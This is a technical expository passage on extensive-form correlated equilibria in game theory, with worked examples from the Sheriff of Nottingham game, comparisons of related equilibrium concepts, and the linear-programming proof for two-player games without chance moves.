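The other benchmark is a simplified version of the board game Sheriff of Nottingham. A smuggler secretly loads between 0 and n_max illegal items. The smuggler and the sheriff then bargain for r rounds. In each round, the smuggler offers a bribe between 0 and b_max, and the sheriff answers yes or no. Only the last round counts:

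- If the sheriff says yes, the smuggler gets v for each item, minus the bribe, and the sheriff gets the bribe.
- If the sheriff says no, they inspect the cargo. The smuggler pays a fine of p for each item, or receives compensation of s from the sheriff if there are none.

The table gives the payoffs in the best EFCE for v = 5, p = 1, s = 1 and b_max = 2, listing the smuggler's payoff first.

| Largest cargo | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
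|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 3.00, 2.00 | 3.00, 2.00 | 3.00, 2.00 |
| 2 items | 8.00, 2.00 | 8.00, 2.00 | 8.00, 2.00 |
| 5 items | 2.28, 1.26 | 8.00, 2.00 | 8.00, 2.00 |
| 10 items | 1.76, 0.93 | 7.26, 1.82 | 8.00, 2.00 |

Bribes, fines and compensation only move money between the players, so welfare comes entirely from items that get past the sheriff. A sheriff who expects more than two items would rather collect the fines than accept a bribe of 2. This limits the average cargo to two items and welfare to 5·2 = 10. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, 2019) reports the same pattern in larger versions of the game, where the best EFCE had a welfare of 15 with bribes of up to 3 and 25 with bribes of up to 5.

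With one round of bargaining, a bigger ship makes both players worse off. If the ship holds only two items, the smuggler fills it and offers a bribe of 2, and the sheriff accepts. If it holds five, the smuggler could load five and still offer a bribe of 2. The sheriff can't tell the two loads apart, so the sheriff has to inspect more often.

Another round of bribing solves this problem for the five-item ship, even though the bribe in that round has no direct effect on the payoffs. The mediator picks a random passcode from 0, 1 and 2 and recommends it as the first bribe. The smuggler learns the passcode only after loading the recommended cargo. If the first bribe is wrong, the sheriff inspects the cargo, whatever the smuggler offers next. This scheme doesn't work with a single round because the same bribe would have to serve as both passcode and payment.

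A smuggler who overloads the ship has to guess. With three possible passcodes, loading n items is worth

1/3·(5n − 2) − 2/3·n = n − 2/3

to the smuggler. Suppose the recommended cargo is two items, which is worth 5·2 − 2 = 8. A smuggler who loads five items expects only 4⅓, so the passcode is a sufficient deterrent. With ten items, cheating is worth 9⅓, and the mediator has to settle for a less profitable equilibrium. A third round increases the number of passcodes to nine. Loading ten items then has an expected payoff of about −3.6, and the players are back at (8, 2).

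A game with r rounds allows (b_max + 1)^(r − 1) passcodes. When the only possible bribes are 0 and 1, each extra round only doubles that number, and the best EFCE for a ten-item ship needs four rounds to reach its full welfare.

The sheriff can check the passcode without learning how much the smuggler is carrying. In one optimal EFCE for a three-item ship and two rounds, the mediator recommends loading one item or three with equal probability. A correct passcode shows that the smuggler obeyed, but not which of the two cargoes is on board. The sheriff therefore expects two items on average, so inspecting has an expected value of 2, the same as the bribe. The smuggler gets 3 with one item and 13 with three. A smuggler told to load one item could load three instead, but would then have to guess the passcode, which lowers the expected payoff to 2⅓.

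## How does this equilibrium differ from other kinds of correlated play in game trees?

The EFCE is one of several concepts that extend Aumann's correlated equilibrium to game trees. They differ in what the mediator reveals and when, at what point a player must decide whether to obey, and whether players can report anything to the mediator.

| Concept | What a player learns | When the player can refuse | Reports? |
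|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) | the whole plan, before play | after reading the plan | no |
| Autonomous correlated equilibrium | at each stage, a move for every information set of that stage | after each message | no |
| Extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) | each move, at its information set | after reading a move, which ends the advice | no |
| Behavioural correlated equilibrium (BCE) | as in an EFCE | after reading a move, and the advice continues | no |
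| Agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE) | as in an EFCE | after reading a move, but at one information set only | no |
| Extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE) | as in an EFCE | at each information set, before reading the move | no |
| Normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE) | the whole plan, before play | before reading the plan | no |
| Communication equilibrium | a move in reply to each report | at any time, and the player can also lie | yes |

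A player who knows less when deciding has fewer ways to profit from disobedience, so more distributions are equilibria. Most of the concepts therefore form a chain. If we compare the outcomes they allow, meaning the probabilities with which play ends at each leaf, each set contains the one before it:

Nash ⊂ NFCE ⊂ autonomous ⊂ EFCE ⊂ EFCCE ⊂ NFCCE

The set of AFCEs contains the set of EFCEs but is on a separate branch from the chain. Communication equilibria don't fit into the chain. Neighbouring sets in the chain are equal in some games, but each inclusion is strict in others. The first two sets differ in Chicken, for example, because a mediator can give both players a payoff of 5 and no Nash equilibrium can.

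### One message or several

The autonomous correlated equilibrium uses a device, introduced by Forges in the 1980s, that receives no input and sends each player one message per stage. Players know which stage they are in, but a message can't depend on what its recipient has seen, so it has to list a move for every information set the player might be at.

This is enough to achieve the EFCE outcome in Chicken with an exit, which no NFCE can do. The mediator sends "In" at the first stage and waits until the second stage to send "yield" or "dare".

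Sending one message per stage doesn't help in the game of the student and the professor. The student moves only once, and the message for that stage lists a signal for each type, so a bad student can read the good student's signal and copy it. Every autonomous correlated equilibrium therefore ends in refusal, as every NFCE does. An EFCE can hide the good student's signal from a bad student because players see only the recommendations for the information sets they reach.

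### Refusing the advice before reading it

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players accept or refuse the advice before they read it, and those who accept must follow it. Moulin and Vial introduced the idea for payoff tables in 1978. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games*, applied it to game trees as the normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE). They wanted a form of correlation that needs only one message to each player, sent before the game, because some players, such as colluding bidders in an auction, may be unable to communicate once it has started.

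Their example shows how much a mediator can gain from this. Two players move simultaneously, and the payoffs depend on a number k greater than 1. With k = 9 they are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 0 | −81, 0 | −81, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −81, 0 | 1, 0 | −81, −1 |

The mediator draws Top–Left or Bottom–Middle with probability ½ each. Player 1 expects 5 from accepting the advice and would lose heavily by choosing a row independently. Player 2 gets 0 from accepting and expects ½·1 + ½·(−1) = 0 from refusing and playing Right, so player 2 has no reason to refuse.

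This would fail if player 2 could read the advice first, because "Left" reveals that player 1 will play Top, and switching to Right then yields 1 instead of 0. To prevent that switch, the mediator would have to pair Left with Bottom at least as often as with Top, and player 1 loses 81 each time Left is paired with Bottom. The mediator therefore does best by always recommending Bottom–Middle, which has a welfare of 1. The coarse equilibrium has a welfare of (k + 1)/2, or 5 here, so the gap grows without limit as k rises.

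Each player has only one information set, so it makes no difference whether the mediator reveals plans or moves. The example therefore separates NFCE from NFCCE and EFCE from EFCCE.

Farina and colleagues defined the extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE) in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*. At each information set, the player decides whether to accept the next recommendation before seeing it. Accepting binds the player only for that move, and a player who refuses receives no further recommendations.

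A small game shows how an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) differs from a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE). Two players each pick red or blue without seeing the other's choice, and get 4 each if they match and 0 otherwise. Player 1 can then pay 1 to give player 2 a gift worth 3. The mediator picks one colour at random, recommends it to both players, and then recommends that player 1 give the gift. This is an NFCCE, where players decide whether to follow the mediator before seeing any recommendation. Player 1 gets 3 by following, but would average at most 2 by playing independently, and player 2 also does better by following. It is not an EFCE, because player 1 can follow the colour recommendation and then refuse to give the gift, which yields 4.

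In an NFCCE, player 1 must accept or refuse all the advice at once. Accepting is worth 4 − 1 = 3. Refusing means guessing the colour and keeping the money, which is worth ½·4 = 2. Player 1 therefore accepts, and the payoffs are (3, 7). In an EFCCE, player 1 would accept the advice about the colour and then refuse the advice about the gift. Player 1 therefore never gives the gift, and the best payoffs are (4, 4).

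The same ordering appears in the Sheriff game with a ten-item ship, two rounds and bribes of up to 2, where Farina and colleagues computed a maximum welfare of 9.08 for EFCE, 9.57 for EFCCE and 13.64 for NFCCE. In every other Sheriff or Battleship instance for which they had both numbers, EFCE and EFCCE had the same maximum welfare, and the NFCCE's was higher. In Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, all three were equal. In practice, whether players decide to follow a recommended move just before or just after reading it seems to matter much less than whether they have to decide once for the whole game.

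The higher welfare of an NFCCE depends on the strong assumption that players who accept the advice cannot later deviate from it. In the table above, a player 2 who has accepted the advice and reads "Left" would prefer to switch to Right. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, describe the mediator as essentially playing for everyone who accepts. This fits people who hand their decisions to a program or an agent better than people who only receive advice.

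### Treating each information set as a separate player

An agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE) applies Aumann's definition as if a different agent made the decision at each information set. Each agent has its player's payoffs but controls only one move and assumes that the others will obey. A player can therefore disobey at one information set but must follow the advice afterwards.

This matters even in a game with one player. The player first chooses Out, for a payoff of 1, or In. After In, the player chooses Left for 2 or Right for 0. Suppose the mediator recommends Out, and Right in case the player goes In. The first agent expects 1 from Out and 0 from In, because the second agent would play Right. The second agent never gets to move, so it can't gain by disobeying. These recommendations are therefore an AFCE with a payoff of 1.

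It isn't an EFCE, because one player controls both moves and can get 2 by playing In and then Left. In every EFCE of this game, the player gets 2. AFCE and EFCE can differ only if a player may move more than once during the same play. The student has two information sets but reaches only one in each play, so every AFCE outcome in that game is also an EFCE outcome.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Cheval and colleagues show that an NFCCE is not always an AFCE, using a game in which two players choose among d, s and ℓ without seeing each other's choice. This refutes Celli and colleagues' claim that every NFCCE is also an AFCE, which would have placed all these concepts in a single chain of inclusions.

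| | d | s | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **s** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **ℓ** | 2, 2 | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

The mediator draws (s, ℓ) or (ℓ, s) with probability ½ each, so each player's expected payoff is 3. A player who opts out before seeing a recommendation expects only 2 from d, 2.5 from s or 0.5 from ℓ, so the distribution is an NFCCE. It isn't an AFCE, because a player who is told to play ℓ gets 1 by obeying and 2 by switching to d.

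An AFCE need not be an NFCCE either. In the one-player game, a player who could refuse before the start would never accept advice that leads to a payoff of 1. Neither set contains the other, because an NFCCE restricts when a player can disobey and an AFCE restricts how many moves the player can change. Cheval and colleagues also consider an agent-form coarse correlated equilibrium, which combines both restrictions. Every AFCE and every EFCCE is also an equilibrium of this kind.

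### Reporting to the mediator

In a communication equilibrium, which Myerson and Forges introduced in 1986, players can also send the mediator messages about what they have seen. The mediator can remember these messages and use them when advising other players. Players can lie or stay silent. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider mediators who ask players for all their information and then recommend moves. In equilibrium, no player gains from any combination of lying to the mediator and disobeying its recommendations.

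Reports to the mediator help when one player knows something that another needs to know. Suppose player 1 sees the result of a coin toss but has no move that could reveal it. Player 2 has to guess the result, and both get 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. In a communication equilibrium, player 1 reports the result, the mediator passes it on, and both players get 1. In every other concept in the table, the mediator's draw is independent of the coin, so each player's expected payoff is ½. Zhang and Sandholm give a larger example in which a mediator who learns about a chance move can make both players better off than in any NFCCE.

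But in the student-professor game, reporting achieves less than sealed envelopes. A bad student can claim to be good and then follow the advice meant for a good student, and a good student can do the reverse. Both types must have the same chance of acceptance, because otherwise one of them would lie. As in an NFCE, the professor then refuses everyone.

In an EFCE, the bad student can't get the good student's password by lying, because each player in effect proves where they are in the game before receiving advice.

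In Zhang and Sandholm's full-certification equilibrium, the mediator remembers its conversations with all players, who can prove which information set they have reached or say nothing, but can't lie. A good student can then prove it, and the mediator can tell the professor to accept. The mediator treats a silent student as bad. The payoffs are (2, 8), which an EFCE approaches only as the number of possible passwords grows. Zhang and Sandholm show that the concept becomes an EFCE if the mediator remembers only its conversation with the player who is about to move.

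They argue that many suggested applications of correlated equilibrium, such as bargaining through a central marketplace, should use communication or certification equilibria instead, since a real mediator could remember players' reports and act on them. The best such equilibrium is also easier to compute in general. The argument is convincing when a mediator takes part throughout the game. It is weaker when the device is only a set of envelopes prepared in advance, or when the players don't want anyone to collect their private information.

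### Advising a player who has disobeyed

In a behavioural correlated equilibrium (BCE), the mediator keeps sending recommendations to players who have disobeyed, and those players must still want to follow them. *On the Outcome Equivalence of Extensive-Form and Behavioral Correlated Equilibria* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that BCEs and EFCEs allow exactly the same outcomes, even though the BCE condition looks much stricter because a player who deviates gets more information.

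In one example, two players each choose between events X and Y. Player 1 prefers X and player 2 prefers Y. If they attend the same event, the player who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. Otherwise, both get 0. Before the choice, player 1 can secretly buy an upgrade that adds 1 to player 1's payoff if the players meet.

The mediator recommends no upgrade, and then sends both players to X or both to Y with equal probability. Each player expects 1.5. Suppose that player 1 buys the upgrade anyway:

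- If the advice stops, player 1 has to guess. Going to X is worth ½·3 = 1.5 and going to Y is worth ½·2 = 1, so the upgrade brings no gain.
- If the advice continues and still names the right event, player 1 meets player 2 every time and expects ½·3 + ½·2 = 2.5.

The distribution is an EFCE, but it isn't a BCE if the advice after an upgrade always matches player 2's event. The mediator can fix this by always recommending X after an upgrade. Player 1 then learns nothing from the recommendation and is willing to follow it, because player 1 would choose X without advice. The upgrade is again worth 1.5. Obedient players never buy the upgrade, so the outcome is the same as before.

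The general conversion works in the same way:

1. Draw a profile from the EFCE.
2. For each information set that a player's plan rules out, find the recommendation that the player must have disobeyed to get there.
3. Compute the player's best continuation, using only what the player had learned by the time of that recommendation and assuming that the others obey.
4. Put the move from this continuation in the envelope.

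The new slips contain only information that a disobedient player could have worked out alone. They don't affect anyone else's incentives, because those envelopes can be opened only after that player disobeys. The conversion takes polynomial time if the EFCE is given in a suitable compact form, and it gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding a BCE. Earlier methods could take time exponential in the size of the tree.

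Cutting off a disobedient player is a convenient rule, but the mediator could achieve the same outcomes without it. The player is deterred by the loss of useful advice, so giving useless advice works as well as giving none. The mediator doesn't always need to make the advice useless, either. In one BCE that Zhang and Sandholm describe, a player who disobeys by passing up a much better move would still receive valuable advice afterwards.

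### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

A common objection to EFCE, as to Nash equilibrium, is that it permits empty threats. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market with one incumbent. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can either share the market, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, which gives each firm −1.

The mediator recommends "stay out" to the first firm and "price war" to the incumbent. The first firm would get −1 from entering, so it stays out. If it entered anyway, the incumbent would open its envelope and find the recommendation to start a price war, which would give it −1 when it could get 1.

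This is still an EFCE, because every term in the inequality for trigger deviations is multiplied by the probability of reaching the information set. Here that probability is 0, so the incumbent's condition is 0 ≥ 0, whatever recommendation its envelope contains.

A BCE doesn't rule out the price war either. It requires that players be willing to follow advice after their own disobedience, but the incumbent moves only after the other firm's disobedience.

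Some punishments are credible. In the small Battleship game, player 2 punishes a disobedient second shot by sinking player 1's ship, which player 2 is happy to do. In the Sheriff game, an inspection after a wrong passcode is credible if the sheriff takes the mistake as a sign of a full ship, but not if the sheriff attributes it to a slip by an honest smuggler with one item on board. The definition of EFCE doesn't specify which of these the sheriff should believe.

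One remedy is subgame perfection, which requires players to be willing to obey in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single point and doesn't split any information set. The incumbent's decision is a subgame, so the mediator has to recommend sharing the market, and the first firm enters. An algorithm can build one such equilibrium backwards by finding an EFCE for each of the smallest subgames, replacing those subgames with their expected payoffs, and repeating. This takes one EFCE computation per subgame.

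Subgame perfection often adds little because many games have few subgames. In Kuhn poker, players don't see each other's cards before the end, so every decision point after the deal shares an information set with points that follow a different deal. Here, subgame perfection adds nothing to the original definition.

Marchesi and Gatti (2020), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, proposed a stricter remedy. It uses Reinhard Selten's (1975) idea of a trembling hand, that players occasionally make mistakes. Players make every move with at least some small probability, so play can reach every information set, and bad advice at any of them lowers a player's expected payoff. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

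Marchesi and Gatti apply this test to the larger game that includes the mediator's recommendations. A distribution is an extensive-form perfect correlated equilibrium (EFPCE) if obeying every recommendation is a perfect equilibrium of that game. In the market example, the first firm sometimes enters by mistake. However rare these mistakes are, an incumbent who is told to start a price war does better by sharing the market, so an EFPCE cannot rely on that threat.

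In other games, requiring an EFPCE instead of an ordinary EFCE changes only recommendations that obedient players never see. In one example, player 1 first chooses a or b. After a, player 1 can secure at least 1, while b leads to at most ½, so every EFCE recommends a. An ordinary EFCE can recommend anything after b, but an EFPCE must give good advice there too, in case player 1 chooses b by mistake. For instance, if player 2 has one move there that gives a payoff of 1 and another that gives 0, the mediator must recommend the move that gives 1.

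The mediator must therefore prepare a slip for every information set, including those that a player's own plan rules out. Reduced strategies omit exactly these slips, so they aren't enough for an EFPCE.

Every perfect equilibrium is an EFPCE, so at least one EFPCE always exists, and every EFPCE is an EFCE. Marchesi and Gatti also showed how to find an EFPCE in polynomial time for any number of players, with or without chance moves. Their algorithm uses an existing method for finding one EFCE to solve a series of linear programs in which players make smaller and smaller mistakes. Finding one equilibrium therefore still takes polynomial time when empty threats are ruled out.

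Marchesi and Gatti left open whether the best EFPCE can be found in polynomial time, even in two-player games without chance moves, where the best EFCE can be. The compact description that makes the EFCE problem easy doesn't cover the extra slips in EFPCE.

Communication equilibria also differ in whether the mediator can make mistakes. In Myerson's sequential communication equilibrium of 1986, the mediator can tremble, so a player who receives surprising advice may attribute it to a mistake by the mediator. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* rules out such mistakes, so the player has to conclude that an opponent has deviated. Under this stricter rule, considering only mediators who collect reports and recommend moves is no longer enough.

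## Why is a small linear program enough for two players without chance moves?

The inequalities for trigger deviations give a linear program for the best EFCE, but that program can be exponentially large. In *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, von Stengel and Forges proved that a polynomial number of linear equations and inequalities describes all the EFCEs of a two-player game with perfect recall and no chance moves. A much smaller linear program is therefore enough to find the best one in polynomial time.

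The proof replaces μ with a table of joint probabilities and the long list of plans with a calculation that runs backwards from the leaves.

### A student who chooses to be good

In a version of the student and professor game without a chance move, the student chooses to be good (G) or bad (B) and then sends the signal X or Y. The professor sees only the signal. The payoffs are again (4, 10) for accepting a good student, (6, 0) for accepting a bad one and (0, 6) for refusing.

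If the student learns the whole plan in advance, the professor never accepts anyone. Suppose the plan is "G, then X" and the professor might accept X. The student would do better by playing B and then X, because the chance of acceptance is the same and acceptance then gives the student 6 instead of 4. So the professor can never accept a student who follows a recommendation to be good. The professor is guaranteed 6 by refusing everyone and would lose that 6 by accepting a bad student, so in every NFCE the professor refuses everyone and the payoffs are (0, 6).

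With sealed envelopes, the mediator can always recommend G and use the signal, X or Y, as a password chosen by coin toss. The mediator's slips to the professor recommend accepting only that signal. The student can open the envelope containing the password only after choosing G. A student who obeys gets 4, while one who chooses B has to guess the password and gets ½·6 = 3 on average. The professor always faces a good student, and gets 10 from accepting and 6 from refusing. The distribution is therefore an EFCE with payoffs (4, 10). Their sum of 14 is the highest in the tree, so no EFCE has a higher total payoff.

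### A table of joint probabilities

A correlation plan describes the mediator's draw by the probabilities of sequences instead of whole strategies. For a sequence σ of player 1 and a sequence τ of player 2, let

z(σ, τ) = the sum of μ(s, t) over all strategies s that contain σ and t that contain τ.

So z(σ, τ) is the probability that the drawn plans include all the moves in σ and all the moves in τ. (From here on, z is this table and no longer a leaf.) In the example, the student is player 1 and the table looks like this:

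| | ∅ | accept X | refuse X | accept Y | refuse Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **∅** | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **G** | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **GX** | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| **GY** | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| **B, BX and BY** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected payoffs are linear in z. Without chance moves, each leaf corresponds to one pair of sequences, and the entry of z for that pair is the probability that play ends at that leaf. The only leaf with positive probability after X is the one for GX and "accept X", and its entry is ½.

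The table needs only the relevant pairs of sequences. Two information sets, one for each player, are connected if some path from the root passes through both. A pair (σ, τ) is relevant if either sequence is empty or if their last moves belong to connected information sets. All 35 pairs are relevant in this game. If the players first made a public choice between two separate games, player 1's information sets in one game would not be connected to player 2's in the other, and the table would leave out the corresponding pairs.

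A pair can be relevant even if its moves never occur in the same play. GX and "accept Y" are such a pair, because the student's choice of signal and the professor's choice after Y lie on a common path when the student sends Y. The table needs this entry because a student whose slip says X will compare sending X with what would happen after Y.

### The consistency constraints

Write σ(I) for the sequence that leads to player 1's information set I, and σ(I)c for the same sequence followed by the move c. For player 2's information set J and move d, write τ(J) and τ(J)d. The consistency constraints are:

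z(∅, ∅) = 1

Σ z(σ(I)c, τ) = z(σ(I), τ), summing over the moves c at I

Σ z(σ, τ(J)d) = z(σ, τ(J)), summing over the moves d at J

No entry may be negative. The second line applies to each I and each τ that is empty or ends with a move at an information set connected to I. The third line applies in the same way to each J and σ.

These are the equations for a realisation plan, applied to every row and every column. In row GX, the entries for "accept X" and "refuse X" add up to the row's first entry, ½, and so do those for "accept Y" and "refuse Y". Dividing the row by ½ gives the professor's realisation plan when the student's slips show G and X: accept X and refuse Y for certain. Likewise, dividing the column for "accept X" by ½ gives the student's plan when the professor's slip shows "accept X", which is to choose G and then X.

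Every distribution μ gives a table that satisfies these equations, because a strategy that contains the moves leading to an information set contains exactly one move there. The converse can fail in games with chance moves, where each row and each column may be a sensible plan by itself even though no single distribution produces all of them at once.

In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2020) call the set of tables that satisfy the equations the von Stengel–Forges polytope. In any two-player game with perfect recall, this set contains every correlation plan. The theorem depends on showing that it contains nothing else when there are no chance moves.

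One difficulty is that the equations have no natural order. We can fill in an ordinary realisation plan move by move, starting from the empty sequence. But in the table, the entry for GX and "accept X" has to satisfy both a row equation and a column equation. In *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019) point out that the constraints may even form cycles, and show that some are redundant. In the student's game, for example, z(G, ∅) + z(B, ∅) = z(∅, ∅) follows from the equations that involve "accept X" and "refuse X".

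### Drawing the recommendations

We can show that a table comes from some μ by giving a random procedure that draws a pair of reduced strategies and reproduces every entry. The procedure draws one move at a time. When it draws player 1's move at I, it must account for the moves it has already drawn for player 2. But each entry of the table involves only one sequence of player 2, so a single sequence has to represent everything about player 2's plan that matters at I.

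Such a sequence exists because of perfect recall and the absence of chance. Consider all the paths from the root to the points of I. Player 1 has perfect recall, so player 1 makes the same moves on all of them. Since there are no chance moves either, the paths can separate only where player 2 moves. Now walk along these paths from the root, and at each of player 2's points take the move already drawn for player 2. There is only one way to go at each step. The walk ends when it reaches I or when a drawn move leaves all the paths to I. Player 2's moves on the walk, including one that leaves the paths, are called the reference sequence for I. (A chance move could make the walk split, and each branch might then have its own reference sequence.)

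The procedure is as follows, with the roles reversed for player 2's information sets:

1. Choose an information set I that the player's own drawn moves lead to, that has no drawn move yet, and whose reference sequence τ is known.
2. Draw each move c at I with probability z(σ(I)c, τ) / z(σ(I), τ).
3. Repeat until every information set that a player's own drawn moves lead to has a move.

The consistency constraints ensure that the probabilities in step 2 add up to 1. The denominator is never 0 in practice, because the procedure has probability 0 of drawing a combination with z(σ(I), τ) = 0.

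In the student's game, the professor never moves before the student, so the reference sequence for the student's choices is empty. The procedure draws G with probability 1/1, and then X with probability ½ / 1. If it draws X, the moves G and X lead to the professor's information set after X, so the reference sequence there is GX. The procedure then writes "accept" on the professor's slip with probability ½ / ½ = 1.

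The walk to the information set after Y also goes through G, but the student's drawn move X then leaves the paths to Y. The reference sequence is again GX, so the probability of "accept" is 0 / ½ = 0. The procedure therefore writes "refuse" on the slip for Y, even though an obedient student will never send Y. It writes no slip for the student's choice of signal after B, because the drawn plan rules out B.

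### Why cycles do no harm

It would be simplest to go through the information sets from top to bottom, but there may be no such order. Suppose player 1 chooses L or R and player 2 chooses x or y without seeing player 1's choice. Each player then makes a second move, and the first moves determine who goes first:

| First moves | Order of the second moves |
|---|---|
| L, x | player 1, then player 2 |
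| R, x | player 2, then player 1 |
| R, y | player 1, then player 2 |
| L, y | player 2, then player 1 |

Players remember their own moves but never see each other's. For the second moves, player 1 therefore has one information set after L and one after R, and player 2 has one after x and one after y. In the first row of the table, "after L" comes before "after x". In the second, "after x" comes before "after R". In the third, "after R" comes before "after y", and in the fourth, "after y" comes before "after L". These orderings form a cycle, so none of these four information sets comes first.

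This problem never arises in an actual draw. If the first moves are L and x, the drawn strategies need no moves after R or y, and the two remaining information sets have a clear order. The procedure first draws player 1's move c after L, using x as the reference sequence, and then draws player 2's move after x, using Lc as the reference sequence.

The same argument works for every two-player game without chance moves. Suppose the walk to I stops at a point of J because player 2's move there hasn't been drawn yet. The procedure has already drawn both players' moves on the way to that point, so the walk to J arrives at the same point, and the reference sequence for J is known. So whenever the procedure needs a move at another information set before it can continue, it can draw that move first.

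### Why the draws match the table

First, take a pair (σ, τ) that leads to a point of the tree, and suppose that player 1 moves there. If the drawn plans contain σ and τ, the walk to player 1's information set ends at this point and the reference sequence is τ, so the next move is c with probability z(σc, τ) / z(σ, τ). If the plans contain σ and τ with probability z(σ, τ), the product of these two probabilities is z(σc, τ), which is the correct probability for the next point. The same holds where player 2 moves. Since the probability is correct at the root, where z(∅, ∅) = 1, it is correct at every point below.

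That leaves relevant pairs that don't lead to a point, such as GX and "accept Y". Let the last moves of such a pair be c at I and d at J, and suppose that some path passes through J before I. Then no path can pass through I before J. Two paths with opposite orders would have to separate at a point above both information sets. Player 1 can't be the one moving at that point, because player 1 makes the same moves on the way to every point of I. Player 2 can't be either, because player 2 makes the same moves on the way to every point of J. The paths would therefore have to separate at a chance move, and the game has none.

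If player 2's plan contains τ(J)d, the walk to I passes through J and then takes d. The reference sequence for I is then τ(J)d, possibly followed by later moves. Let τ′ be one such sequence. If the plans contain σ(I) and τ′ with the correct probability z(σ(I), τ′), then by step 2 they contain σ(I)c and τ′ with probability z(σ(I)c, τ′). The possible reference sequences don't overlap, and by the row equations their entries add up to z(σ(I)c, τ(J)d), which is the entry we wanted.

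We assumed that the entry for σ(I) and τ′ was correct. Those two sequences either lead to a point of the tree, which is the case above, or form a pair of the same kind with one fewer move by player 1. We can therefore prove all the entries correct by induction on the number of player 1's moves. If I comes before J, the same argument applies with the players' roles swapped. If τ is empty, the sum runs over all the reference sequences for I.

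The procedure also makes it unnecessary to write down μ, even in a game with billions of strategy pairs. The mediator can instead store the table and make at most one random draw per information set.

### Tables made of zeros and ones

Farina describes the converse geometrically. A corner of the von Stengel–Forges polytope is a table in the polytope that is not an average of two others. In any two-player game with perfect recall, the polytope contains only correlation plans if and only if every entry in every corner is 0 or 1.

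A table of zeros and ones describes a single pair of reduced strategies. Its first column shows which moves player 1's strategy contains, its first row does the same for player 2, and every other entry is the product of the first entry in its row and the first entry in its column. Every table in the polytope is a weighted average of corners. If every corner describes a pair of strategies, the mediator can use the weights as the probabilities of choosing each pair. The table for the student and the professor is an average of two corners, one for each password, each with weight ½.

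A mediator can produce only averages of zero-one tables, so it could not produce a corner with fractional entries. The sampling procedure shows that no such corners exist when the game has no chance moves.

### The incentive constraints

The table now replaces μ, but the program still needs to ensure that obeying is at least as good as every trigger deviation. Let A(σ, τ) be player 1's payoff at the leaf that σ and τ lead to, or 0 if they don't lead to a leaf. For each non-empty sequence σ of player 1, define u(σ) by

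u(σ) = Σ z(σ, τ)·A(σ, τ) + Σ u(σd).

The first sum is over player 2's sequences τ, and the second is over every move d that player 1 might make right after σ. So u(σ) is the payoff from all leaves that obedient play can reach after σ, weighted by their probabilities.

Now suppose player 1 receives the recommendation c at I, so that the slips so far spell out σ = σ(I)c, and ignores the mediator from then on. For each information set k of player 1 that is I itself or comes after I, let v(k, σ) be a bound on what player 1 can get from k onwards. For every move d at k, it has to satisfy

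v(k, σ) ≥ Σ z(σ, τ)·A(σ(k)d, τ) + Σ v(l, σ).

The second sum covers the information sets l that player 1 can reach next after move d at k. The first sum weights the payoff from the move player 1 actually makes by the probability for σ, the sequence that the slips recommended. After disobeying, player 1 gets no more slips and so learns nothing about the draw beyond σ. Each probability in the program therefore needs to involve only one sequence of each player.

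These inequalities bound the payoff from the best disobedient plan, working backwards from the leaves. At the last information sets, v must be at least the payoff from the best move. Further up, it must be at least the highest total, over the available moves, of the immediate payoff and the bounds at the information sets that follow. Requiring v to be at least as large as the value of each move is linear, whereas taking the maximum of those values is not. Each information set k needs one inequality per move, while the number of complete plans can be exponential.

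One equation then joins the two calculations:

u(σ(I)c) = v(I, σ(I)c).

If some disobedient plan were worth more than obeying, v would have to be greater than u and the equation would fail. If no such plan is worth more, the equation can hold, because the inequalities allow v to be larger than necessary. Player 2 has the same constraints with the roles reversed.

In the student's game, the constraints reduce to a few comparisons. The table leaves out GY and the professor's slips for Y because they mirror the rows for X. It also leaves out recommendations that start with B because they have probability 0.

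| Slips so far | Obeying | Best different move |
|---|---|---|
| Student: G | 4 | B and a guess: 6·½ = 3 |
| Student: G, X | 4·½ = 2 | send Y: 4·0 = 0 |
| Professor: accept X | 10·½ = 5 | refuse: 6·½ = 3 |
| Professor: refuse X | 0 | accept: 0 |

The first row uses the entry for G and "accept X", which is ½. In the second row, the student also knows the password, so it uses the entries for GX. A student who could read "X" before choosing between G and B could make the deviation that ruins every NFCE, which is to play B and send X. The ½ in that row would make this worth 6·½ = 3, compared with 2 for obeying.

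### One program for every objective

The complete program maximises a linear function of z subject to the consistency and incentive constraints. The function can be the sum of the players' payoffs, one player's payoff, or the probability of a particular ending.

To maximise the student's payoff, for example, the mediator recommends G with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5, and gives the student the password in both cases. A student who is told to be good but chooses B must still guess the password, so obeying is worth 4 and disobeying 3. A student who is told to be bad gets 6, the highest payoff in the game. The professor believes that a student with the correct password is good with probability 3/5. Accepting is then worth 10·3/5 = 6, the same as refusing, so the professor would refuse if the mediator recommended B any more often. The expected payoffs are 4.8 for the student and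 6 for the professor.

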